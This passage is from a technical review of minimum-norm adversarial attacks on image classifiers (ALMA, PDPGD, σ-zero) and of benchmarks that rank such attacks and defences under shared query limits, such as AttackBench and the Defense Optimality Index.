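where D is the distance and d is a version of the difference-of-logits ratio that is positive while the model is still right. The penalty P rises with d. Its slope at the boundary is μ, which plays the role of Carlini and Wagner's weight c, and ρ controls how sharply the penalty curves.

After every step, ALMA measures the slope of P at the current d and moves μ part of the way towards it:

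new μ = α·μ + (1 − α)·slope.

Suppose μ and ρ are both 1 and α is 0.9. If the model still classifies the input correctly, with d = 0.5, the slope is 2.125 and μ rises to 1.11. If it misclassifies the input, with d = −0.5, the slope is 0.44 and μ falls to 0.94. The weight therefore grows until the attack succeeds, then falls so that the distance can shrink. If ten steps pass with neither an adversarial example nor a 5% fall in d, ALMA also multiplies ρ by 1.2.

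Standard augmented Lagrangian methods update μ only after nearly solving the problem for the current weight, which is too slow for an attack of a few hundred steps. Updating μ at every step makes it spike, and the averaging smooths the spikes. On one MNIST image, averaging reduced the final L2 distance from 2.13 to 1.71.

ALMA needs one forward and one backward pass per step. With 1,000 steps, its L1 and L2 versions succeeded on every image for all ten models tested. ALMA's typical median L2 perturbation on CIFAR-10 was 0.38, against 0.40 for FMN and 0.42 for DDN with the same number of steps. Carlini and Wagner's attack reached 0.40 with 78,000 forward passes, and a minimum-norm version of Auto-PGD reached 0.38 with about 5,300.

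Under L1 on ImageNet, FMN found smaller perturbations than ALMA for the typical image, with a median of 7.58 compared with 12.10. But FMN succeeded on only 94% of images, and ALMA did better on the hardest ones. Rony and colleagues present this as a trade-off between a smaller median and more failures. FMN's failures did not make its median smaller, however, because they count a failed attack as an infinite distance, which can only raise the median.

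Their results are geometric means over several models, which can be misleading for success rates. Carlini and Wagner's attack succeeded on only 3% of images for one of the four MNIST models, which pulled its reported success rate down to 40%. If it succeeded on every image for the other three, the ordinary average would be about 76%.

### PDPGD: steps for norms with corners

ALMA's trouble with L1 on ImageNet may come from the shape of the norm. The slope of |δᵢ| is 1 or −1 however small δᵢ is, and it is undefined at zero. If δᵢ is 0.004 and the step size is 0.01, gradient descent moves it to −0.006, then back to 0.004, and never sets it to zero. In an image with many thousands of values, these small nonzero values can add up to a large L1 distance.

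For convex functions, the error of gradient descent after T steps falls in proportion to 1/T if the function is smooth, but only 1/√T if it has corners (cited in *PDPGD*, Matyasko and Chau, 2021). Cutting the error to a tenth therefore takes 100 times as many steps on a function with corners, compared with ten times as many on a smooth one.

Their attack never takes the gradient of the norm. It makes an ordinary gradient step on the attack loss alone, which gives a provisional perturbation v. It then replaces v with the u that minimises

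λ‖u‖ + ½‖u − v‖₂²,

a compromise between a small norm and staying close to v. Optimisation researchers call this a proximal step, and it has an exact solution for each norm. For v = (0.50, 0.49, 0.05) and λ = 0.1, the results are:

| Norm | What the step does | Result |
|---|---|---|
| L2 | shortens the whole perturbation by λ | (0.43, 0.42, 0.04) |
| L1 | moves every value towards zero by λ, stopping at zero | (0.40, 0.39, 0) |
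| L∞ | lowers the largest values to a common cap, removing λ in total | (0.445, 0.445, 0.05) |
| L0 | sets values smaller than √(2λ) to zero | (0.50, 0.49, 0) |

The L1 step produces exact zeros. The L∞ step lowers the two largest values together, which avoids the alternation that Carlini and Wagner worked around with a moving threshold. The L0 step drops a value vᵢ when |vᵢ| is below √(2λ), because keeping it would add λ to the objective, while dropping it adds only vᵢ²/2. For colour images, PDPGD can apply this rule to whole pixels, keeping all three channels if the largest change among them passes the threshold.

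Like ALMA, PDPGD adjusts the balance between the norm and the attack loss as it runs. Matyasko and Chau describe this as a game in which one player chooses the perturbation and the other raises the weight on the loss whenever the model still classifies the input correctly. Each iteration takes one forward and one backward pass, and the proximal step adds very little computation.

They tested three models on each of three datasets, with 500 steps per run and up to 100 random restarts. Their attack had the smallest average perturbation in 35 of 36 comparisons. On an undefended CIFAR-10 network, the averages were 0.0054 for L∞, 0.202 for L2, 2.58 for L1 and 2.9 pixels for L0. Nearly every attack in this comparison succeeded on every image, so the averages aren't lowered by leaving out hard images.

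The gains over the best competing attack were a few percent for L∞ and L2 and much larger for L0. On the same CIFAR-10 network, DDN's average L2 perturbation was 0.211, only 4% larger than PDPGD's. The L2 gain also took much longer to compute, since PDPGD with 100 restarts needed about 10,000 seconds per 1,000 CIFAR-10 images and DDN needed 165.

### σ-zero: a slope for L0

Unlike L1, L0 has a gradient of zero almost everywhere, because it only counts how many pixels changed. Raising a pixel's change from 0.30 to 0.31, for example, doesn't alter the count. Finding the exact minimum L0 would mean choosing among combinations of pixels, a problem with no known fast solution.

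L0 attacks differ so much from other attacks because the gradient step does not account for how many values the perturbation changes. Each attack controls that number with a separate rule. JSMA adds pixels in pairs, Carlini and Wagner's attack removes them one at a time, and FMN and PDPGD discard the smallest changes.

Cinà, Villani and colleagues (2024), in *σ-zero*, put that information into the gradient by replacing the count with a smooth function:

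‖δ‖₀ ≈ the sum of δᵢ² / (δᵢ² + σ), with σ = 0.001.

A change of 0.5 counts as 0.996, a change of 0.1 as 0.91 and a change of 0.01 as 0.09. The slope is steepest at about 0.018, where it is about 1,300 times as steep as at 0.5. Gradient descent therefore pushes small changes towards zero and has little effect on large ones, whereas with L1 it pushes all of them equally.

The attack minimises this sum, divided by the number of input values, plus the logit margin, which stays at zero once the model is wrong. There is no penalty weight to search for. Each step runs as follows:

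1. Compute the gradient and rescale it so that its largest entry is 1 or −1.
2. Take a step and clip the image to the pixel range.
3. Set every change smaller than a threshold τ to zero.
4. Raise τ slightly if the image fools the model, and lower it if not.

The threshold τ is necessary because the smooth count alone leaves tiny changes in every value. The threshold starts at 0.3 and the first step has length 1, so only values whose slopes are at least 30% of the steepest stay changed after that step. The attack then adjusts τ based on success or failure, as DDN does with its radius.

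Each step again takes one forward and one backward pass. Cinà and colleagues compared σ-zero with other L0 attacks on 18 models, with 1,000 steps and the same settings throughout. The table gives the median number of changed values and the time per image for an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 model and an undefended ImageNet model. Every attack listed succeeded on all images with an unlimited budget.

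| Attack | CIFAR-10 median | Seconds | ImageNet median | Seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PDPGD | 63 | 0.64 | – | – |
| FMN | 26 | 0.59 | 12 | 0.73 |
| Brendel–Bethge | 16 | 4.68 | 7 | 231.67 |
| σ-zero | 11 | 0.73 | 5 | 1.18 |

The Brendel–Bethge attack comes closest to σ-zero, but on ImageNet it takes almost 200 times as long. It also needs a misclassified image to start from. When Cinà and colleagues had the attack find its own starting image, it succeeded on only 15% of images for the CIFAR-10 model.

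### Distances that can't be compared

Each of these papers reports that its attack matches or beats earlier ones, but their figures can't be combined into a ranking. AttackBench ranks most of these attacks under equal cost. The papers themselves differ in what they average, how they treat failures and how much tuning they allow:

| Attack | Distance reported | Failed attacks | Tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
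| DDN | median, after rounding to 8 bits | count as the distance to a plain grey image | one setting |
| FMN | median | count as infinite | best of 12 runs per image, or one setting for all images |
| ALMA | geometric mean of several models' medians | count as infinite | one setting for each distance and number of steps |
| PDPGD | mean over images the model first got right | left out | learning rate chosen for each model, up to 100 restarts |
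| σ-zero | median | count as infinite | one setting |

FMN's L0 results depend on how the attack is tuned. Pintor and colleagues attacked the same CIFAR-10 model that appears in the σ-zero table, a 2019 network trained with extra unlabelled data. They report a median perturbation size of 11 with per-image tuning and 17 with one setting, while Cinà and colleagues measured 26 with FMN's default settings. σ-zero also reached 11 on that model, but with only one run per image.

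PDPGD's results differ even more. Matyasko and Chau report averages of 3 to 5 changed pixels on CIFAR-10. Cinà and colleagues report medians of 55 to 75 for the same attack, but they count each colour channel separately. Five pixels contain only 15 channel values, so most of the gap must come from differences in models, tuning and restarts.

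## AttackBench: ranking attack implementations under one query limit

The papers behind these attacks use different models, scores and amounts of computation. According to Cinà and colleagues, the papers also use different code for nominally the same attack. Giving every attack the same number of iterations doesn't equalise the computation, because on a ten-class model an iteration of FMN takes two passes through the network and an iteration of DeepFool takes eleven.

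Cinà and colleagues built AttackBench (AAAI 2025) to remove these differences. They ran every attack on the same models and images with the same query limit, and gave each a single score covering all perturbation budgets. They ranked implementations rather than attacks, so the same attack can appear several times with different scores.

### Earlier objections to comparison at one budget

Wu, Zhou and colleagues (2021) had already shown, in *Performance Evaluation of Adversarial Attacks*, that two correct experiments can rank the same attacks in opposite orders if they test different distances. They plotted success rate against L2 distance on CIFAR-10 for the basic iterative method (BIM), the iterative gradient sign attack that Carlini and Wagner compared with their own, and for a version of BIM with momentum. The momentum version is ahead at small distances, but the curves cross when success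 is close to 100%, and BIM is ahead at larger distances.

Wu and colleagues also found that an attack's best settings can change with the distance. They proposed running each attack with several settings, dividing a range of distances into equal parts, keeping the best result in each part and comparing the areas under the resulting curves. This assumes the attacker knows how to tune the attack for every distance.

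Their area depends on a range that the evaluator picks by hand and on how they draw the curve. By default they fit a fifth-degree polynomial to the points, because lower-degree polynomials sometimes went above 100% or below zero.

The 2019 benchmark DeepSec covered 16 attacks and 13 robust models, but it used a fixed budget, and Carlini found serious flaws in its code. *Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness* plotted complete curves but left readers to compare them by eye.

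### Nine models and 102 implementations

AttackBench uses the whole CIFAR-10 test set and 5,000 ImageNet images. The five CIFAR-10 models are:

- C1, an undefended network
- C2, a network with a provable defence
- C3, an adversarially trained network that learns to be less confident on attacked images
- C4, the k-winners-take-all defence, which masks its gradients
- C5, a 2023 network that combines adversarial training with extra generated data

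One of the four ImageNet models is undefended, and the other three are adversarially trained. Cinà and colleagues included C4 to see which attacks still work when gradients are misleading.

AttackBench tests 20 attacks, using code from six software libraries and from the attacks' original authors. It runs them all untargeted, but still includes the targeted version of Auto-PGD, since any misclassification it finds counts. This gives 102 implementations: 6 for L0, 21 for L1, 42 for L2 and 33 for L∞. A program that supports three norms counts three times, so there are fewer than 102 separate programs.

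The paper and the AttackBench website both report 815 experiments, but the total comes to 650. Cinà and colleagues ran 102 implementations on five CIFAR-10 models, which makes 510 experiments. For ImageNet, they dropped implementations that had done badly on CIFAR-10 and ran the remaining 35 on four models, which makes 140. The extra 165 equals the number of L∞ experiments on CIFAR-10 (33 × 5), so someone may have counted those twice. The detailed CIFAR-10 results in the extended version of the paper fit the smaller total, with 21, 42 and 33 entries per model for L1, L2 and L∞.

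### Counting queries and stopping at 2,000

AttackBench leaves each attack's code and default settings unchanged. It wraps the model in software that counts every forward and backward pass, separately for each image. Once an attack has used 2,000 passes on an image, the wrapper returns a correct prediction on every forward pass and a gradient of zero on every backward pass. The attack can keep running without crashing, but it can't make further progress on that image.

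The wrapper also records the smallest successful perturbation the attack tries. This corrects the "silent success" error that Pintor and colleagues found in several libraries.

Cinà and colleagues count passes because they take the most computation in an iteration and because the count is the same on any computer. They set the limit at 2,000 passes so that an attack using one forward and one backward pass per step can run for 1,000 steps. Attack papers commonly use 1,000 steps, and Cinà and colleagues consider that enough for attacks to converge.

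Fixed-budget attacks such as PGD don't return a distance, so AttackBench finds one by searching over ε:

1. Run the attack at a starting budget: 100 for L0, 10 for L1, 1 for L2 or 1/255 for L∞.
2. If it fails, double ε. If it succeeds, halve ε.
3. Once one budget has failed and another has succeeded, keep testing the midpoint between the largest failure and the smallest success.
4. Stop after ten runs in total.

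Suppose a fixed-budget L∞ attack can break an image at a perturbation size of 5/255 but no lower. It fails at 1/255, 2/255 and 4/255 and succeeds at 8/255. Six more runs narrow the gap between 4/255 and 8/255 to a sixteenth of 1/255. The ten runs share the 2,000 queries, so each gets about 200, enough for 100 steps of PGD. A minimum-norm attack runs only once and can use all 2,000 queries in that run.

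### From a robustness curve to an optimality score

A stronger attack produces a lower robustness curve ρ(ε), so the area under the curve can summarise its strength across all budgets:

area(ε₀) = the integral of ρ(ε) from ε = 0 to ε = ε₀.

This area has a simple meaning. Each image adds 1/N to the height of the curve until ε reaches the distance that the attack needs for it, where N is the number of images. The image therefore adds 1/N times that distance to the area, or 1/N times ε₀ if the distance is larger. So

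area(ε₀) = the mean of min(dᵢ, ε₀) over all images,

where dᵢ is the attack's distance for image i. An image that the model already misclassifies has a distance of zero and adds nothing. An image that the attack can't break counts as ε₀, so an attack can't improve its score by failing on hard images, as it can when a paper averages only over successes.

The area alone can't be compared between models, because a model with higher accuracy or greater robustness has a larger area under any attack. Cinà and colleagues therefore compare each attack with the best results for the same model. For every image they take the smallest distance that any attack in the benchmark found. The robustness curve for these distances is the empirical frontier, and ε₀ is the budget at which it reaches zero. The optimality score is

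optimality = (ρ(0)·ε₀ − the attack's area) / (ρ(0)·ε₀ − the frontier's area),

where ρ(0) is the model's accuracy on unmodified images. The product ρ(0)·ε₀ is the area for an attack that breaks nothing before ε₀, so that attack scores 0. An attack that matches the frontier on every image scores 1.

(The conference paper prints ρ(ε₀) where this formula has ρ(0). On the frontier ρ(ε₀) is zero by definition, so the printed formula would give weaker attacks higher scores. The surrounding text and the extended version both use the accuracy on unmodified images.)

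Take four images that the model classifies correctly, and two attacks, A and B:

| | Attack A | Attack B | Best of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distances for images 1 to 4 | 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 1.0 | 0.3, 0.3, 0.8, 0.9 | 0.2, 0.3, 0.6, 0.9 |
| Success rate at ε = 0.3 | 25% | 50% | 50% |
| Success rate at ε = 0.6 | 75% | 50% | 75% |
| Area up to ε₀ = 0.9 | 0.525 | 0.575 | 0.500 |
| 0.9 minus the area | 0.375 | 0.325 | 0.400 |
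| Optimality | 0.94 | 0.81 | 1 |

B would rank higher in a paper that tests only ε = 0.3, but A would rank higher if the paper tested only ε = 0.6. A ranks higher on optimality because its lead on images 1 and 3 outweighs B's lead on the other two. A's distance of 1.0 on image 4 counts as 0.9, where the curves stop.

Cinà and colleagues call the score on one model local optimality. Global optimality, which determines the ranking, is the plain average of these scores over the models for a dataset. The figures below are global scores in percent unless they refer to one model.

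### The leading attacks

The next table lists the three best attacks for each norm, with each attack represented by its best implementation. "Targeted Auto-PGD" tries several target classes in turn. VFGA is a fast L0 attack that stops as soon as it succeeds.

| Dataset | Norm | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | L0 | σ-zero, 98.4 | FMN, 85.3 | VFGA, 80.2 |
| CIFAR-10 | L1 | PDPGD, 93.2 | Auto-PGD, 90.9 | FMN, 90.4 |
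| CIFAR-10 | L2 | DDN, 92.9 | Auto-PGD, 92.9 | Targeted Auto-PGD, 92.2 |
| CIFAR-10 | L∞ | Targeted Auto-PGD, 97.6 | Auto-PGD, 97.5 | BIM, 94.6 |
| ImageNet | L0 | σ-zero, 99.8 | FMN, 87.5 | VFGA, 71.2 |
| ImageNet | L1 | Auto-PGD, 98.0 | PDPGD, 97.3 | Targeted Auto-PGD, 94.8 |
| ImageNet | L2 | DDN, 98.6 | Targeted Auto-PGD, 98.1 | BIM, 97.3 |
| ImageNet | L∞ | Targeted Auto-PGD, 99.2 | PDPGD, 98.2 | FMN, 98.2 |

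Only the L0 norm has a clear winner. For the other norms, the top two attacks are at most 2.3 points apart, and DDN and Auto-PGD tie under L2 on CIFAR-10.

Auto-PGD's results are the most surprising. It is a fixed-budget attack, so it has to divide its queries among ten perturbation budgets, yet it matches or beats minimum-norm attacks that use all their queries on one search. Cinà and colleagues conclude that Auto-PGD with a search over ε is a practical way to find small perturbations.

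No attack reaches 100, so even the leaders miss smaller perturbations that other attacks find.

High scores can take a lot of computing time. Under L1 on ImageNet, Auto-PGD beats PDPGD by 0.7 points but takes about three times as long, even though it uses fewer queries. Much of this time is due to the software. The search over ε usually needs a different ε for each image in a batch, and AdvLib is the only library that lets an attack do this. On C5 under L1, AdvLib's version of Auto-PGD took less than a third as long as the original.

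At the other extreme, VFGA needed only about 400 queries per image on CIFAR-10. With no limit on ε, its success rate was 94.4% on CIFAR-10 but 63.6% on ImageNet.

### What the strong attacks have in common

Nearly all the high-scoring attacks discard the length of the gradient. Some rescale the gradient to a fixed length, and others use the best step of a given size under the norm, such as the sign of the gradient for L∞. The gradient's length depends on how confident the model is, which is a poor indicator of how far the image is from the decision boundary. With a normalised gradient, the attack's step size determines how far the image moves.

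The attacks that rank first also reduce their step size during the run, which lets them get closer to the decision boundary. Fewer of the leading attacks use momentum or Adam.

These patterns come from comparing complete attacks, and Cinà and colleagues didn't add or remove one feature at a time. BIM uses a fixed step size and still comes third in two of the eight rankings. Croce and Hein did isolate the step rule, and replacing the best fixed-step PGD with Auto-PGD lowered robust accuracy by less than two points. Shrinking steps probably help, but they don't explain most of the difference between leading and weak attacks.

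### One attack, several scores

Differences between implementations can be much larger than differences between leading attacks. The FMN and Carlini–Wagner figures below are averages of the published per-model scores. ART is the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox, a widely used library, and EAD is an attack that adds an L1 penalty to Carlini and Wagner's objective.

| Attack | Norm and dataset | Higher score | Lower score |
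|---|---|---|---|
| Auto-PGD | L1, CIFAR-10 | 90.9 (original) | 25.6 (ART) |
| Auto-PGD | L2, ImageNet | 95.9 (AdvLib) | 36.2 (original) |
| Auto-PGD | L∞, ImageNet | 97.0 (AdvLib) | 39.1 (original) |
| FMN | L2, CIFAR-10 | 90.8 (AdvLib) | 53.9 (Foolbox) |
| Carlini–Wagner | L2, CIFAR-10 | 81.8 (AdvLib) | 64.8 (TorchAttacks) |
| EAD | L1, CIFAR-10 | 70.0 (Foolbox) | 53.3 (ART) |

Cinà and colleagues attribute the first gap to the number of random restarts. ART's Auto-PGD uses five by default, while the original and AdvLib versions use one. If each run takes 100 steps, a failure at one budget uses up to 1,000 queries instead of 200, and two failures exhaust the limit. The search over ε then ends before it has tried smaller budgets. ART's version still broke 98.8% of images, but with perturbations much larger than necessary.

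Restarts may not be the only cause. On the undefended model, ART's version scores 95.8 under L2 but 12 under L1, with the same default number of restarts. The original code uses a specialised attack, APGD-L1, for L1. The best linear step under L1 changes a single value, which soon reaches the edge of the pixel range. APGD-L1 accounts for the range and spreads each step over several of the values with the steepest gradients. If ART's version lacks this change, the two programs run different algorithms under the same name.

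For the ImageNet gaps, Cinà and colleagues point to the default loss, which is cross-entropy in the original code and the difference-of-logits ratio (DLR) in AdvLib. This is also an incomplete explanation. The same two versions perform about equally well on CIFAR-10 under L∞, where the original scores 97.8 on C2 and AdvLib's scores 90.8. A change of loss that costs 58 points on one dataset and sometimes helps on another would be unusual, so a second difference in the code or its settings seems likely. (The paper's own list of leading attacks also groups the two L2 versions on ImageNet as giving similar results, which contradicts the scores of 95.9 and 36.2 in its text.)

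Some implementations use more queries than necessary. The original FAB and ART's Carlini–Wagner attack use the gradient of the difference between two logits, but they compute each logit's gradient separately and subtract, which takes two backward passes. Subtracting the logits first gives the same gradient with one backward pass. The extra pass raises each step from two queries to three, so the 2,000-query limit allows about 667 steps instead of 1,000.

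Rounding also affects the ranking. AdvLib has two versions of DDN, one labelled "NQ", apparently for no quantisation. The NQ version averages 92.9 on CIFAR-10 under L2, which ties for first place, while the ordinary version averages 88.5 and would rank below FMN. DDN's tie therefore seems to depend on leaving out the rounding to 8-bit values that was part of the original attack.

Other programs failed outright. The extended version of the paper lists five problems:

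- The original Brendel–Bethge code crashes if its starting images aren't all misclassified.
- TorchAttacks' DeepFool crashes if a label equals the number of classes.
- TorchAttacks' FAB has no working code for L1.
- ART's JSMA has no untargeted mode.
- Foolbox's FMN can crash during the L0 projection.

A researcher who tests a defence with a weaker implementation of an attack could greatly overstate its robustness without making any obvious mistake. In *Evaluating the Evaluators*, Cinà, Pintor and colleagues (2025) advise checking an attack's code, including its restarts and default loss, before using it to judge a model.

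### Scores for attacks that did nothing

Some published optimality scores conflict with the definition of optimality. Under L2, TorchAttacks' Auto-PGD made one forward pass and no backward passes per image on each of the five CIFAR-10 models, so it never started searching. Its 5.2% success rate on the undefended model must consist of images that the model already misclassified. By definition, its optimality there should be 0, but Cinà and colleagues list it as 66.2. They list scores between 56.1 and 70.9 for the other four models.

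One possible cause is how the software draws the curve. If an attack breaks no images, the program may have only two points, full accuracy at ε = 0 and zero accuracy at ε₀, and may join them with a straight line. That would halve the attack's area and give it a score somewhat above 50, which matches all these scores.

This error would hardly affect the leading attacks, which break nearly every image and have thousands of points on their curves, but it does affect the list of the worst attacks. TorchAttacks' Auto-PGD averages 63 under L2 and isn't on that list, while Foolbox's DeepFool is on it with 40.6, even though it broke at least 98.3% of images in both of its listed results.

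### How the score depends on the other attacks

Optimality measures how close an attack comes to the best results in a pool, and the pool may be weak. L0 has only six implementations on CIFAR-10, against 42 for L2. σ-zero's score of 98.4 means it usually found the smallest perturbation among those six. An attack outside the pool might find much smaller ones, and adding it would lower σ-zero's score even though σ-zero's own results hadn't changed.

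Cinà and colleagues address this by continuing to add attacks. The benchmark stores each attack's results, so a new attack only has to run once before the software can update the frontier and every score. They also point out that earlier comparisons used far fewer attacks and didn't combine their results. Trebiani, Cinà and colleagues have since released the benchmark as a software library, described in *AttackBenchLib*, and added another attack, SuperDeepFool, but their list of supported attacks doesn't include σ-zero. An L0 frontier built from that list alone would probably give FMN a much higher score than its current 85.3.

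The pool also determines ε₀, so adding an attack can change how two others compare even when their own results stay the same. Suppose we add a third attack, C, to the example, and it needs a distance of 0.5 on every image. The frontier becomes 0.2, 0.3, 0.5 and 0.5, so ε₀ falls from 0.9 to 0.5. A and B now both score 0.80, because A's advantage on image 3 is at distances above the new limit.

C scores zero because breaking an image exactly at ε₀ adds nothing to the score. Yet its mean distance of 0.5 is the smallest of the three, and it is the only attack that breaks all four images at ε = 0.5.

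A benchmark with thousands of images is more likely to have the opposite problem, because the hardest image sets ε₀. If the original example had a fifth image on which A and B both needed a distance of 5, ε₀ would rise to 5 and the scores would become 0.989 for A and 0.983 for B. The gap would shrink from 13 points to less than one, even though the attacks would differ on the first four images exactly as before. Attacks with close scores near the top of the ranking may therefore differ noticeably at the budgets that people use.

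### The choice of models and default settings

The average over models can hide an attack's strengths. Under L2, AdvLib's FAB scores between 86 and 97 on four of the CIFAR-10 models but 1.2 on C4, the model with masked gradients. Its average is 75, but would be 94 without C4, second only to DDN. Under L∞, it scores 98.4 on C3 and 0.6 on C4. FAB is therefore a good choice for many models but a poor one for a defence that might mask its gradients.

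ALMA has the highest L2 score of any implementation on C5, at 98.4, but it misses the top five because it scores 62.5 on C3 and 37.6 on C4.

Default settings favour attacks that work well without tuning. Cinà and colleagues use them to avoid configuring some attacks better than others, and to let anyone add an attack without adapting it to the benchmark. Most users probably run attacks with default settings too, so the ranking is realistic in that respect. It is less informative about how well each method can perform when experts tune it, which Wu and colleagues wanted to measure.

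Foolbox's version of the Brendel–Bethge attack scores 30.9 under L2 on CIFAR-10, among the worst results in AttackBench, but this score is a fair measure only of the default program, not of the method. On the undefended model, the program averaged 634 forward passes and no backward passes. It used those queries to look for a misclassified image to start from and almost never reached the part of the method that shrinks the perturbation. In the tests of σ-zero, where the attack was given suitable starting images, its results were the closest to σ-zero's.

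### Who gains from a limit of 2,000

The limit suits some attacks better than others. Cinà and colleagues cite the DDN, FMN and ALMA papers as examples of the usual 1,000 steps, so AttackBench runs those attacks at a length their designers had tested. Several of the people who created AttackBench also helped design these attacks and σ-zero. Shared models and query counts still leave less room for bias than a comparison in an attack's own paper.

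The query limit could hurt Carlini and Wagner's attack the most. In their comparison of losses, it took about 400,000 queries for each image and target, 200 times the limit in AttackBench. Cinà and colleagues therefore made an exception to their rule about default settings and shortened the whole search to fit into 2,000 queries. AdvLib's version still scores 96.0 on the undefended model and 94.4 on C5, within about two points of DDN on both. Most of the gap between the two attacks' averages comes from C2 and C3, where the shortened attack scores 58.2 and 81.3. The published results don't show how much of that gap a longer run would close.

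Attacks also get no credit for queries they leave unused. On ImageNet under L1, EAD scored 90.7 with about 600 queries, while Auto-PGD, which ranked first, scored 98.0 with almost 1,400. Someone with many models to test might prefer EAD, or run it first and use Auto-PGD only on the images that need more work.

Scionis and colleagues similarly object that giving every attack the same number of queries wastes computation, because some attacks in their experiments had little left to gain after 100 or 200 queries. They also object that AttackBench judges each attack in isolation, when two attacks that fail on different images can be more useful together than the two highest scorers. They use optimality to choose combinations of attacks and divide a single allowance of queries among them.

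## Thirty defences ranked across norms and budgets

AttackBench ranks attacks on a fixed set of models. Scionis and colleagues instead rank defences. They run ensembles of several strong attacks on 30 published defences and find that the ranking often changes when the budget or norm changes.

### Models and attacks

The 30 defences are 20 CIFAR-10 models, labelled C1 to C20, and ten ImageNet models, labelled I1 to I10. These labels are unrelated to AttackBench's C1 to C5. Twelve of the CIFAR-10 models were adversarially trained against L∞ perturbations, four against L2, two against L0, one against L1, and one against L1, L2 and L∞ together. All ten ImageNet models were adversarially trained against L∞ perturbations. Every test uses 1,000 images per model and norm, so a difference of 0.1 percentage points corresponds to one image.

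The attack pool has seven minimum-norm attacks: σ-zero, FMN, PDPGD, a related L2 attack called PDGD, ALMA, DDN, and a new version of Auto-PGD. One run takes 500 steps, or 1,000 queries. Each method can also make nine targeted runs, one for each of the most likely wrong classes, and all except ALMA and DDN can make five more from random starting points. A method can therefore use up to 15,000 queries on one image.

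That is more than the largest ensemble may use in total. Scionis and colleagues set limits of 4,000, 8,000 and 12,000 queries per image and looked for a good way to divide the queries. They chose the division using 17 of the models and tested it on the other 13.

### Dividing the queries

An ensemble's distance for an image is the smallest that any of its runs has found. The best division of queries would make these distances as small as possible, but there are far too many divisions to try. Scionis and colleagues use a greedy algorithm, which makes the best single improvement at each point and never goes back:

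1. Start with no queries given to any run.
2. List every allowed increase for a single run, in steps of 100 queries up to 1,000.
3. For each increase, compute how much it would raise the ensemble's optimality (AttackBench's score), averaged over the 17 models. Divide that gain by the number of extra queries.
4. Make the increase with the largest gain per query.
5. Repeat until no further increase fits the limit or helps.

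Suppose 100 more queries for one attack would add 0.2 points, while 1,000 queries for another would add 1.5. The first gains 0.002 points per query and the second 0.0015, so the algorithm picks the first.

The algorithm only adds queries, so the 4,000-query ensemble is part of the 8,000-query one, which is part of the largest. A user can start with the smallest ensemble and extend the same run later.

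| Norm | 4,000 queries | 12,000 queries |
|---|---|---|
| L0 | σ-zero 3,200, PDPGD 600, FMN 200 | σ-zero 8,500, PDPGD 3,200, FMN 300 |
| L1 | Auto-PGD 2,900, PDPGD 800, FMN 300 | Auto-PGD 9,000, PDPGD 2,700, FMN 300 |
| L2 | Auto-PGD 1,600, PDGD 1,400, ALMA 1,000 | PDGD 6,100, ALMA 3,000, Auto-PGD 2,900 |
| L∞ | Auto-PGD 3,200, FMN 800 | Auto-PGD 7,500, PDPGD 3,500, FMN 1,000 |

DDN came first in both of AttackBench's L2 rankings, yet no L2 ensemble includes it. ALMA missed AttackBench's top five on CIFAR-10 but gets a full run even in the smallest ensemble. The models may partly explain this, since most of ALMA's shortfall in AttackBench came from two of them. But an attack also adds less to an ensemble if it does well on the same images as the other members, however well it does alone.

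### Auto-PGD with a moving budget

AttackBench had to run Auto-PGD ten times per image to find a distance. The new version, APGD_min, changes ε during a single run and can spend all its queries there:

- The starting ε is DeepFool's estimate of the distance to the boundary, which FMN also uses.
- After a step that fools the model, ε shrinks towards the size of the best perturbation so far. After a step that doesn't, ε grows. These changes get smaller as the run goes on.
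- The step size rises and falls in proportion to ε.
- At Auto-PGD's checkpoints, the attack can halve the step size and return to the best adversarial example it has found.

For L1, the attack keeps the special steps and projection of APGD-L1. The evidence for the new version is that the greedy algorithm allocates most of the queries to it under L1 and L∞. Scionis and colleagues don't compare it directly with repeated runs of the old version.

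### How the ensembles compare with AutoAttack

AutoAttack tests one budget at a time, so a single run doesn't produce a curve to score. Scionis and colleagues ran it at ten budgets per model and joined the results with straight lines to get a curve. They also compared robust accuracy at just the standard budgets, which are 12 for L1, 0.5 for L2 and 8/255 for L∞ on CIFAR-10, and 40, 3.0 and 4/255 on ImageNet. The table covers the 13 test models and the 12,000-query ensembles. The AutoAttack means are averages of the published scores for each model.

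| | L1 | L2 | L∞ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models where the ensemble matches or beats AutoAttack over the whole curve | 13 | 12 | 10 |
| Mean optimality of the ensemble | 98.9% | 99.6% | 99.6% |
| Mean optimality of AutoAttack | 97.8% | 97.1% | 99.2% |
| Models where the ensemble matches or beats AutoAttack at the standard budget | 10 | 13 | 5 |
| Mean amount by which the ensemble lowers robust accuracy further | 0.6 points | 1.5 points | −0.2 points |

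At the standard L∞ budget, the ensemble ties AutoAttack four times, beats it once by 0.2 points, and never loses by more than 0.9 points. AutoAttack's results are slightly better overall, and it uses fewer queries. It stops attacking an image once it has fooled the model on it, so it uses between 192 and 6,691 queries under L∞ across the 13 models, while the ensemble always uses 12,000.

The ensembles help most under the L2 norm. On the ImageNet model I3, AutoAttack reduces robust accuracy to 20.3% at the standard budget, and the ensemble reduces it to 15.5%. On three other ImageNet models from the full set of 30, robust accuracy is three to four percentage points lower with the ensemble than with AutoAttack.

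The comparison of whole curves somewhat favours the ensembles. Joining AutoAttack's results with straight lines can make it look weaker than it is, because a straight line between two points on an upward-bending curve lies above the curve. The frontier for the optimality score also comes from the same seven methods as the ensembles, so their score does not fall when AutoAttack finds a smaller perturbation than any of those methods. AutoAttack is still the better choice for a single L∞ figure, but the ensembles need less computation for a whole curve because AutoAttack must be rerun at every budget.

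The smallest ensemble is a weaker substitute. With 4,000 queries under L1, it matches or beats AutoAttack at the standard budget on only two of the 13 models.

### The Defense Optimality Index

To rank the defences, Scionis and colleagues use AttackBench's idea in reverse. For each image they take the largest distance that any of the models holds out to under the ensemble's attack. These distances describe an imaginary defence that is as robust on every image as the best real one, and its robustness curve is the defence frontier. A model's score is

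Defense Optimality Index (DOI) = area under the model's curve / area under the defence frontier,

with both areas running from ε = 0 to the budget at which the frontier reaches zero.

As in AttackBench, each area is a mean distance. The limit here is the largest distance for any model on any image, so no distance is truncated. The DOI is therefore the model's mean distance divided by the frontier's, with a distance of zero for images that the model already misclassifies. The frontier's mean is the same for every model, so ranking by DOI is the same as ranking by mean distance.

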